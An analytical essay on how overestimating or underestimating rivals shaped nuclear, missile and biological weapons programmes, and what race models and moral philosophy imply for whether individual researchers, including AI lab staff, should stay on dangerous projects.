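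The United States would have built intercontinental missiles even without the missile gap scare, since Eisenhower had given the Atlas missile top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. But RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. McNamara's advice is a good example, because a planner who doubles the requirement to be safe has no reason to cut it when the threat turns out to be small.

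### Two later overestimates

In September 1999 American analysts forecast that by 2015 the United States would most likely face intercontinental missiles from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq, in addition to those of Russia and China. A commission led by Donald Rumsfeld had argued the year before that the United States might get little warning of new missiles, and the analysts now gave more attention to what each country could do, as well as what it was likely to do.

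By the end of 2015 neither Iran nor Iraq had tested an intercontinental missile. North Korea had put a satellite into orbit, and it tested its first intercontinental missile in 2017. The analysts were therefore wrong about Iran and Iraq and roughly right, though early, about North Korea. Their forecast strengthened the case for missile defence. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that restricted such defences, and it has since spent tens of billions of dollars on interceptors. Because North Korea did eventually build the missiles, supporters can fairly say the interceptors were insurance against a real danger.

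The overestimate of Iraq did much more harm. In October 2002 American analysts judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The Bush administration had other reasons for invading, so the estimate did not cause all the Iraqi deaths that followed, and a war is an imperfect guide to the harm a weapons programme might do. But the case shows that an overestimate can do more than make a country spend too much on defence.

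### When the rival was further along than expected

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American intelligence had put the most likely date at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. The surprise alarmed Washington, and within five months President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

It is hard to find harm from this error that a larger American programme would have prevented. The United States already had well over a hundred atomic bombs, and more would not have stopped the Soviet test. A better estimate might have led it to improve its air defences or rebuild its army sooner. Some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin readier to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. If so, the bomb contributed to a war that killed millions of people, but the Soviet Union would have had it whether or not the Americans saw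 it coming.

Underestimating Iraq came closer to causing serious harm. Before the 1991 war, American analysts knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear weapon, but they missed much of the work. Afterwards, international inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly by a method used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War that Western experts had assumed nobody would use again. Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb. The error did little harm because Iraq invaded Kuwait before it had one, then lost the war and had to admit inspectors. If Saddam had waited, the coalition that drove his army out of Kuwait might have faced a nuclear-armed opponent. A larger American arsenal would not have helped, since the United States already had about 20,000 nuclear weapons. It needed better information about Iraq, which the inspectors supplied.

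The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, one of Ellsberg's colleagues at RAND, argued in the journal Foreign Policy in 1974 that Americans had drawn the wrong lesson from the missile gap. He compared the forecasts that defense secretaries gave during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. The Soviet force grew fast. An American estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

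A reply in The New York Review of Books argued that the history of the previous twenty years showed "quite the reverse", and that the threat had seldom turned out greater than the analysts' worst case. Both sides could find evidence for their view, because the longer period includes the bomber and missile gaps and Wohlstetter's decade does not. Estimates of what missiles could do mattered as well as estimates of their number. In the 1970s, when outside experts in the Team B exercise were accusing the CIA of complacency, Americans worried that Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in their silos. This "window of vulnerability" never existed, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), because the Americans had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles' capabilities.

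Wohlstetter's finding still matters because it shows that American estimates were not always too high. But the low forecasts do not seem to have done much damage, since the United States kept its ability to retaliate throughout. A larger American programme would probably not have prevented the Soviet build-up either, because the Soviet Union was already far behind when it began building.

### Why estimates lean towards alarm

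Analysts have reasons to overestimate threats even if nobody tells them to. When they miss a threat, the result may be an attack that everyone can see, followed by an inquiry into who failed, as after Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September. False alarms are harder to notice, because if a government arms against a threat that does not exist, its leaders can say that the weapons deterred an attack. The CIA's review of the missile gap was secret and came seven years after the error. The main exception is Iraq in 2003, where the false alarm led to public inquiries because it had helped to start a war.

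Underestimating a rival can also lead to overestimating it later. Analysts who had missed Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 did not want to miss it again, and by 2002 they were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had no weapons, much as Groves had done with Germany.

Officials are also too sure of their judgements in general. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four military colleges, one run by NATO and the others in Canada, Norway and the United States, and in most classes over 90 percent took part. In each survey, they estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, making 63,130 judgements in total. Most statements were about present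 facts and some were about the future.

Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Friedman scored each person by the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

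Friedman also tested whether officials tend to believe whatever statement they are asked about. For 280 questions, some officials got one version and others its opposite. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average estimates for the two versions should add up to 100 percent. They added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 percent for 244 of the questions.

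Officials would presumably also overrate the chance that a rival is far from a weapon if asked about that, so this is not specifically a bias towards seeing threats. But governments usually ask how likely the rival is to be close. If the extra 10 points are split equally between the two versions of a question, each answer will be about five points too high, which alone could push an estimate over a 5 percent threshold. Friedman recommends making analysts consider several explanations together. In 2002 they concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, when the tubes were for ordinary rockets. He suggests they might have done better if they had assessed both possibilities at once.

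Nearly a third of the statements that officials rated at 10 percent were true, which a worst-case reasoner could cite in support. Friedman advises moving such estimates closer to 40 percent. That may suit quick judgements about questions that could easily go either way, but it doesn't justify raising the 1 in 400 chance of a German bomb after the Strasbourg papers to 40 percent. The study measures intuition, as Friedman says, and officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Intelligence agencies also vary. He cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that were underconfident, and another of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation that were very overconfident at first but improved over time.

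### Mistaken races

In *Are you really in a race?*, a warning to people working on AI, Haydn Belfield argues that the chief harm of overestimating a rival is that dangerous weapons arrive sooner. He thinks the United States would not have rushed to build the atomic bomb or intercontinental missiles if scientists and other experts had not believed that first Germany and then the Soviet Union was ahead, and pressed for a response. He suggests that the first mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and the second a large missile force by about five years. He also attributes the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s at least partly to a mistaken belief that the Americans were cheating.

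These dates are guesses about what would otherwise have happened, and the decade is the more plausible one. The Manhattan Project used about 0.4 percent of America's national income at its peak in 1944, and a peacetime government might well have refused to spend that much on an unproven idea. The five years are harder to accept, because American work on missiles was already a high priority before Sputnik.

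Belfield also links the missile gap to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, revealed America's superiority in a speech. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and that he responded with the largest nuclear test in history nine days later. The speech may have made relations worse, but it did not cause the test. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, and Cabell had warned in early September that one might be coming.

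In the comments on the essay, a reader named Stefan pointed out that Belfield mentions cases of underestimation and of accurate estimates but draws his lessons only from the two mistaken races. Belfield agreed that two cases cannot show a pattern and that he could be accused of picking them because they ended in error. He had meant them as a cautionary tale. Another reader, Christian, thought the essay showed some hindsight bias and asked what would have happened if the worst fears had been right. Belfield replied that the decisions of 1939 to 1942 and of about 1957 to 1959 were defensible on what people knew then, but he was struck that the arms build-up continued after better information arrived in 1944 and 1961.

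That reply makes Belfield's case narrower and better, but it is hard to reconcile with his advice that people should be "highly confident" a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. If highly confident means 90 percent, the threshold formula implies that racing needlessly is nine times as bad as failing to race against a real rival. Hardly anyone would have accepted that about Hitler in 1942, and evidently he doesn't either. His advice to find out whether the rival is racing is sound at any threshold that leaves room for doubt.

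### How far the record supports the premise

Japan is the clearest case of a country that underestimated a rival's atomic bomb and then suffered for it. In 1943 a committee of Japanese physicists working for the navy concluded that a bomb was possible, but that even the United States would have difficulty making one during the war. Two years later American bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Overestimation did far less harm in the bomber gap and the missile gap, so the premise is right that facing such a weapon without an answer can be catastrophic. But a larger Japanese programme would almost certainly have failed, because the country lacked the uranium and the industry, so hardly any of the harm counts towards U.

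The American cases have a different limitation. The United States was already heavily armed when the Soviet Union tested its bomb, when Soviet missile numbers overtook its own and when inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme. These surprises may have done it little harm because it had not stopped work after 1945. The record therefore provides little evidence of how harmful it would be to have no programme at all, and worst-case reasoners can reasonably rely on the Japanese case and their own judgement on that question.

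The record is more informative about whether to expand a programme that can already answer the rival. Underestimates did no clear harm that more American weapons would have prevented, while overestimates led to unnecessary weapons and contributed to at least one disastrous war. When McNamara proposed in 1962 to buy twice the weapons the country required, he was weighing too many weapons against too few, but even with too few by his standard, the United States could still have destroyed the Soviet Union. Underestimating the rival would therefore have done much less harm in that decision than in a decision to have no deterrent, so the error-cost ratio was lower.

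## When both rivals assume the worst

When McNamara bought more missiles than the United States needed, Soviet leaders had to decide how to respond. The threshold formula does not account for that decision. A rival that sees a programme continue may speed up its own, start one, or give up because it is too far behind.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the measures one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke countermeasures. The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described it a year later. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts it with ordinary life, where putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Countries can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open,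 but the same ships could seize Germany's trade and colonies in any quarrel.

Suppose a country wants only to keep what it has, but builds weapons because it is unsure of its neighbour. The neighbour sees the weapons but not the motive, so it builds some too. The first country knows that it means no harm and assumes the neighbour knows this as well, so it takes the response as a sign of aggression and builds more. Both countries are now worse off, and each has what looks like proof that it was right to worry. Jervis writes that leaders who do not understand this process think money is the only cost of arming, and that when in doubt they can "play it safe" by building more. In the threshold formula, they set O, the regret from overestimation, too low.

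Jervis found a good example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three possibilities. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would. Jervis points out that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

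A country that could survive being caught unprepared can wait to see what a rival does. Americans were divided over the hydrogen bomb partly because they disagreed about whether the United States was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme thought it had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

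The dilemma also depends on what each side most wants. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, every hunter would rather help to catch a stag than chase a rabbit alone, but will chase the rabbit if the others seem likely to. Fear alone can therefore ruin the hunt, and reassurance can prevent this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so reassurance is not enough unless the two will meet again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that people who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

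### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational people could frighten each other into a fight that neither wanted. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think this.

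In the version of his answer published in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that small suspicions do not grow in this way if both sides calculate and know the basic odds. Suppose two countries each gain 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.5. Each has a 20 percent chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps by accident, and both know this. Holding back is then worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back, and thinking about each other's fears gives neither a reason to attack. If the chance is 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50 percent, and below that the suspicion does not affect their choice.

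Each side's fear increases the other's when both become gradually more likely to attack as they become more afraid. A nervous householder behaves like this, and so can a calm government with an imperfect warning system. To avoid missing a real attack, the government decides to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and retaliate when there has been no attack. Its rival, now in more danger, lowers its own standard of evidence. Both end up less safe, though each adjustment was reasonable. Schelling showed that two equally trustworthy sides, if they had to have identical warning systems, would do better with none.

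A government that needs less evidence of a threat before it builds weapons will more often build against a threat that does not exist, and its rival cannot easily tell that mistake from ambition. Nesse's smoke detector is a poor guide here because a false alarm does not make a fire more likely, while building weapons in error can prompt the rival to build its own. Schelling's more reassuring result also assumes that both sides know the basic odds, which rivals with secret programmes do not.

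### A rival that responds

Suppose a rival's monopoly on a weapon would cause a loss of 1,000. A government programme to counter it causes an average loss of 21, mostly from a 2 percent chance that the programme ends in disaster. The rival has a 4 percent chance of getting the weapon if the government stops the programme, but a 10 percent chance if the government continues, because the rival then tries harder.

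| | Chance that the rival gets the weapon | Average loss from the rival | Loss from the programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Continue, averting 90% of the harm | 10% | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Continue, averting 70% of the harm | 10% | 30 | 21 | 51 |

Continuing is better than stopping only if the programme averts more than 81 percent of the harm from the rival's weapon. A government that expects to avert 70 percent should therefore stop, but it will wrongly conclude that it should continue if it uses the same probability for both choices. If it uses 4 percent for both, continuing seems to lead to a loss of 33, which is less than the loss of 40 from stopping. If it uses 10 percent for both, stopping seems to lead to a loss of 100. Using 10 percent for both is an easy mistake to make, because intelligence officers observe the rival while the programme is running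 and report that figure.

Starting a programme can also make it harder to stop, by creating the threat that later justifies it. Suppose the rival has already built laboratories in response, and stopping now would lower its chance only from 10 to 8 percent. Stopping then leads to an average loss of 80, so the government should continue even if the programme averts only 70 percent of the harm.

The rival's response can also favour continuing. If the programme discouraged a rival and cut its chance of success from 4 percent to 2, continuing would lead to a loss of 27 even with the weaker protection. A rival that knows nothing about the programme cannot respond to it. Germany seems to have known too little about the Manhattan Project to react, so using a single probability was reasonable in 1942. It was much less reasonable in the Cold War, when each side was watching the other. The figures here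 are invented, and nobody has measured how far one country's programme raises a rival's chance of success.

### Soviet biological weapons

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield suggests that the Soviet Union may have expanded its biological weapons programme because it assumed the worst about a rival that had already stopped its own. Specialist histories support only part of this account.

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or keeping such weapons. But the American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspection from the British draft, so neither side could check whether the other was complying. According to *The Biological Weapons Program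 of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme, which dated from 1928, at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities and a large test site. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people.

American officials had encouraged Soviet suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

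Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote in their history of the Soviet programme that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax (Bangor Daily News, *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Soviet intelligence never found a place where a secret American programme could have been running. Party documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, though they date from long after the decision. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) gives other likely causes: Soviet leaders saw wider threats from abroad, the military had its own way of acquiring weapons, and biologists who had fallen behind the West used the army's interest to get support for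 genetic engineering. The papers that would settle the matter are still secret.

Superiors gave scientists in the programme a simpler explanation, that the Americans would use the convention as cover to keep developing weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who later moved to the United States, came to think that the highest officials must have known this was false, according to a passage of his quoted in The New York Review of Books. If he is right, officials who did not believe the claim misled some of the people who assumed the worst.

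The Soviet programme grew after the American one ended, so the case gives limited support to the idea that fear makes rivals race. It also shows that a rival may not stop when the other side does. Keeping the American programme would probably not have averted much harm, though, because the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation.

### Can one country know what another intends?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that a country can never be certain of another's intentions. Analysts can count missiles, but they cannot see what leaders intend, and those leaders may change their minds or lose power. He concludes that great powers have to fear one another and gain as much power as they can. Jervis is less pessimistic but agrees that governments cannot bind their successors.

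Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, two other political scientists, reply that restraint can reveal intentions, because a peaceful country will sometimes take steps that would require an aggressor to give up too much. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo describes two versions of this view. She connects Kydd with the version in which the revealing steps include withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation, and Glaser with the version in which they are changes in armaments, such as a one-sided cut in forces. Observers learn little from promises, because an aggressor can make them just as easily.

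Suppose there is an even chance that a rival is hostile. A peaceful rival would have a 60 percent chance of making a large one-sided cut in its forces, and a hostile one a 10 percent chance. The chance that the rival is hostile then falls from 50 to about 14 percent if it makes the cut, and rises to about 69 percent if it does not.

Even if Mearsheimer is right that certainty is impossible, this reply can still be correct, because the action threshold requires only a probability. His claim supports premise 1, that nobody can rule out the threat, but it does not show how likely the threat is. Only when combined with premise 4, the premise in dispute, does it support continuing no matter how unlikely the threat is.

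A more practical objection to Glaser and Kydd is that leaders may not notice restraint. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: American judgements of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency, American judgements of it during Reagan's second term, and British judgements of Nazi Germany. Leaders often ignored costly signals and relied on their own theories and on impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence organisations concentrated on counting weapons. Leaders who already distrusted an adversary tended to dismiss reassuring steps as tricks or the result of economic trouble.

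Restraint also reveals only the intentions of the country that shows it. When Nixon ended the American biological programme, he gave Soviet leaders good evidence of American intentions but learned nothing about theirs. To judge those, the Americans needed to see how the Soviet Union responded, and without inspections they could not.

Judging a rival's motives generously can also be disastrous. Jervis writes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War had begun. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but it helped to destroy Europe.

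### How racing affects safety

Rivals who are developing a dangerous technology can also harm each other by neglecting safety to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this with AI in mind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

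Every team minds losing to the same degree, which the model represents as enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team does not care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues worked out what each team would do if every team chose its best response to the others. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
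|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger falls when capability matters more than cutting corners, and when enmity is lower. More teams usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 0 percent in the first row rises to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger. Teams that know nothing about their capabilities all choose the same level of safety. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to win. When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, and if the two are close it has to take large risks to stay ahead. But their results also show that sharing information can reduce the danger. A weak team that does not know how far ahead it is takes needless risks, and at low enmity this can matter more than the danger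 of a close race.

In the journal version of their model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made its practical lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the assumption that the highest score always wins with one in which luck plays a part, and a quantity called decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 99 percent of the time if it is 50. They found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the benefit of discovering that one side is far ahead outweighs the danger of discovering that the two are close.

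In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The game was simplified, and governments may behave differently, but the result suggests that leaders who wrongly believe they are behind will take more risks.

In the Armstrong model, ignorance makes teams safer when they treat every capability as equally likely. A worst-case reasoner instead assumes that the rival is close. Suppose a team's real lead is 0.8 and enmity is 1. If the team knows its lead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If it assumes the worst and acts as though its lead were only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

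## From a country's stake to one person's decision

The losses in the threshold formula fall on whole countries, but Rotblat controlled only whether the Manhattan Project had one more physicist. A country's reason to continue a programme may therefore not be a reason for each of its workers to stay.

### One worker's share

Suppose a country's regret would be 19 if it stopped wrongly and 1 if it continued needlessly, which gives a threshold of 5 percent. If one worker supplies a thousandth of the programme's protection and a thousandth of its harm, the worker's regrets are 0.019 and 0.001, and the threshold is still 5 percent. The same is true for any share s, because s cancels out of sO/(sO + sU). Being one of thousands of workers is therefore not a reason to stay or to leave.

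Being replaceable also makes a person's choice matter less. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone equally good would take over the job, leaving removes on average only a tenth as much protection, and a tenth as much harm, as it would if nobody did. So "if we don't do it, someone else will" is not a reason to stay, though people usually mean it as one. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) points out that the claim is also overstated, since people know only that others might do it.

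A person has more reason to stay on a dangerous programme if their replacement would do more harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers George a job, and he learns that the next candidate would take the work in more dangerous directions.

The threshold does change when the worker's share of the protection differs from their share of the harm. By December 1944 the United States was so far ahead of Germany that one more physicist at Los Alamos could hardly have made anyone safer from Hitler, but that physicist still brought a usable bomb closer. The table starts from a ratio of 19 to 1.

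| Worker's protective effect | Worker's contribution to harm | Ratio | Threshold for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| A tenth | A tenth | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| A tenth | Unchanged | 1.9 to 1 | about 34% |
| Unchanged | A tenth | 190 to 1 | about 0.5% |

The 34 percent assumes that the worker's contribution to harm counts only if the threat is not real. But some harms, such as the risk of an accident, exist either way. In that case, a ratio of 19 to 1 means that the worker averts a loss of 20 and adds a loss of 1. If the 20 falls to 2, the regret from leaving when the threat is real is only 1, and the threshold rises to 50 percent.

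People in the same programme can therefore have different thresholds. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. He accused the company and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed that the danger was real. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but he also defended the company as trying its best. It can be consistent for someone who works on making the technology safer to stay while someone who works on making it stronger leaves. However, safety research may also contribute to the harm by helping a company build stronger models sooner.

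### Options between staying and leaving

Suppose the worker has a third choice, which is to leave but stay ready to return if the evidence of a threat grows stronger. If the threat is real, the worker comes back late and loses some of the protection, for a regret of 4 instead of 19. If there is no threat, staying ready causes a regret of 0.1.

| | Regret if the threat is real | Regret if it is not | Average at 2% | Average at 10% |
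|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Leave for good | 19 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.90 |
| Leave but keep ready | 4 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

With these invented figures, keeping ready is the best choice when the chance of a real threat is between about 0.7 and 18 percent. Staying is best only above 18 percent, compared with 5 percent when the only alternative was to leave for good. A worker who considers only staying and leaving can therefore choose badly even with correct arithmetic.

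Staying ready to return reduces the regret from underestimating a rival, because the decision to leave can be reversed. Rotblat never ruled out going back to such work, and wrote forty years later that if a similar situation arose, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way". Pugwash History (2009) suggests that this had more to do with a scientist's exactness than with any intention to return. In practice he moved into medical physics, and after some years away he would have had less to offer. The option also depends on warning, because people who return will be too late if the rival can go from the first clear sign to a finished weapon faster than a team can be rebuilt.

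Defensive or verification work does less harm if a country has overestimated its rival, and still gives some protection if the threat is real. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who read the Strasbourg papers for the Alsos mission, did more to settle the question of a German bomb than another designer at Los Alamos could have. Isidor Rabi turned down the post of Oppenheimer's deputy and kept working on radar, though he visited Los Alamos as an adviser. But radar guided bombers as well as warning of them. The philosopher John Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, argues that there are no inherently defensive weapons, only defensive missions. An anti-missile system that can stop a first strike can also protect an aggressor from retaliation. Verification work is less open to this objection, because instruments that detect a uranium plant cannot destroy a city, though a country could use a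 list of its rival's plants to choose targets.

A worker can also stay on the programme but set conditions on how the work is used, which limits the harm if the rival's capabilities have been overestimated. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the signatories warned that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". More than 160 people from Google signed. They could do so anonymously, which protected their jobs but made it harder for an employer to know whom it might lose.

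An employer can change the terms it sets. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职* (2026), a Chinese account of Coxon's resignation, the company's 2023 policy was to pause training if the risk was too high. Since February 2026 it delays development only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. If Anthropic assumed the worst about its competitors, it would rarely believe it was in the lead, so it would rarely delay. Someone who joined because of the 2023 policy therefore needs their own conditions for continuing to work there.

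Pressing for better intelligence reduces the chance of being wrong, and one person's effect on it need not be proportional to their share of the work. Suppose a country continues its programme when the chance of a real threat is only 2 percent. A worker who supplies a thousandth of the programme improves the average result by 0.0006 by leaving. An investigation that settled for the whole country whether the threat was real would improve it by about 0.9, after allowing for its cost. A worker with more than about a 1 in 1,500 chance of prompting an investigation would do more good by pressing for one than by resigning. A person can also do both, or ask for a change in the conditions of the race, as more than a thousand employees of AI companies did in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

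### Moral limits on taking part

Some objections to staying rest on principle rather than on adding up losses. Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle, said late in life that it distressed him to see it kill peaceful people, and that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it to protect his country. Forge thinks this consolation fails because weapons research produces designs, and a design outlasts the emergency that justified it. Engineers at Los Alamos worked out how to set off a bomb by implosion, squeezing its core with explosives, and the world's thermonuclear weapons now use that method. Forge's principle is that people should not knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. He adds that scientists should do weapons research only when their country faces an immediate threat of aggression.

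In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge allows an exception to the duty not to do such research when a threat is immediate. But a worst-case reasoner who treats every threat they cannot rule out as immediate could satisfy this rule in any year of the Cold War. The rule therefore also needs to require that the threat be sufficiently likely. The German threat met any reasonable minimum for Rotblat in 1939, when Germany had just invaded his country.

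A second objection is that doing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Warren Quinn's explanation that people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, which a bystander could turn onto a track where it would kill five others. She holds that the bystander must not turn it. If she is right, a worker who thinks the programme and the rival are equally likely to cause equal catastrophes should leave, even though average losses would be the same either way.

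The formula can include part of this objection. If harm that a worker helps to cause counts five times as heavily as harm that the worker fails to prevent, a ratio of 19 to 1 becomes 3.8 to 1, and the threshold rises to about 21 percent. Replaceability is harder to include. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a victim to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same if Franz stays at home. Judged by average losses, Franz's choice makes no difference, but Howard-Snyder says the stand-in does not make Franz's act any less wrong. Most work on a weapon is far more remote from killing. Still, anyone who accepts her judgement cannot excuse taking part only by saying that another person would have done the job.

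Work on a dangerous programme usually creates only a risk of harm, and moral rules against causing harm are hard to apply to risks. A ban on every action that might kill an innocent person would rule out driving a friend to the airport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* considers forbidding an action only if the chance that it kills an innocent person reaches some limit, such as 0.1 percent. It objects that any particular limit looks arbitrary and that, as with a cut-off for tiny probabilities, acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If a thousand workers each add 0.002 percent to the chance of a disaster, each is far below the limit, but together they add 2 percent.

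People may also be unsure which moral view is right. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that people should, where possible, weight how strongly each view favours an option by their confidence in that view. Suppose a physicist is 80 percent confident that only outcomes matter, which makes staying better than leaving by 1, and 20 percent confident that helping to make the weapon is a serious wrong, which makes staying worse by 10. The weighted average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so on this approach the physicist should leave. If the physicist followed only the view they found more likely, they would stay.

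It is hard to choose the 1 and the 10 because the two views have no common unit. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, also points out that the rule, like other expected-value reasoning, can let a tiny probability of enormous stakes decide the outcome. Under the rule, a physicist with the slightest belief that the work is infinitely wrong would have to leave.

Refusing on principle can also leave other people in grave danger. In the summer of 1942, when the chance of a German bomb was perhaps one in three, a physicist who stayed out of the Allied project to keep a clear conscience was accepting a serious risk on behalf of everyone Hitler might have bombed. Rotblat felt this in 1939, when he feared for the ideals of science if the Nazis won, as he explained in his National Security Archive interview. Refusal is therefore not automatically innocent, but this argument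 depends on the evidence of the threat and the worker's power to reduce it, and both had nearly disappeared by December 1944.

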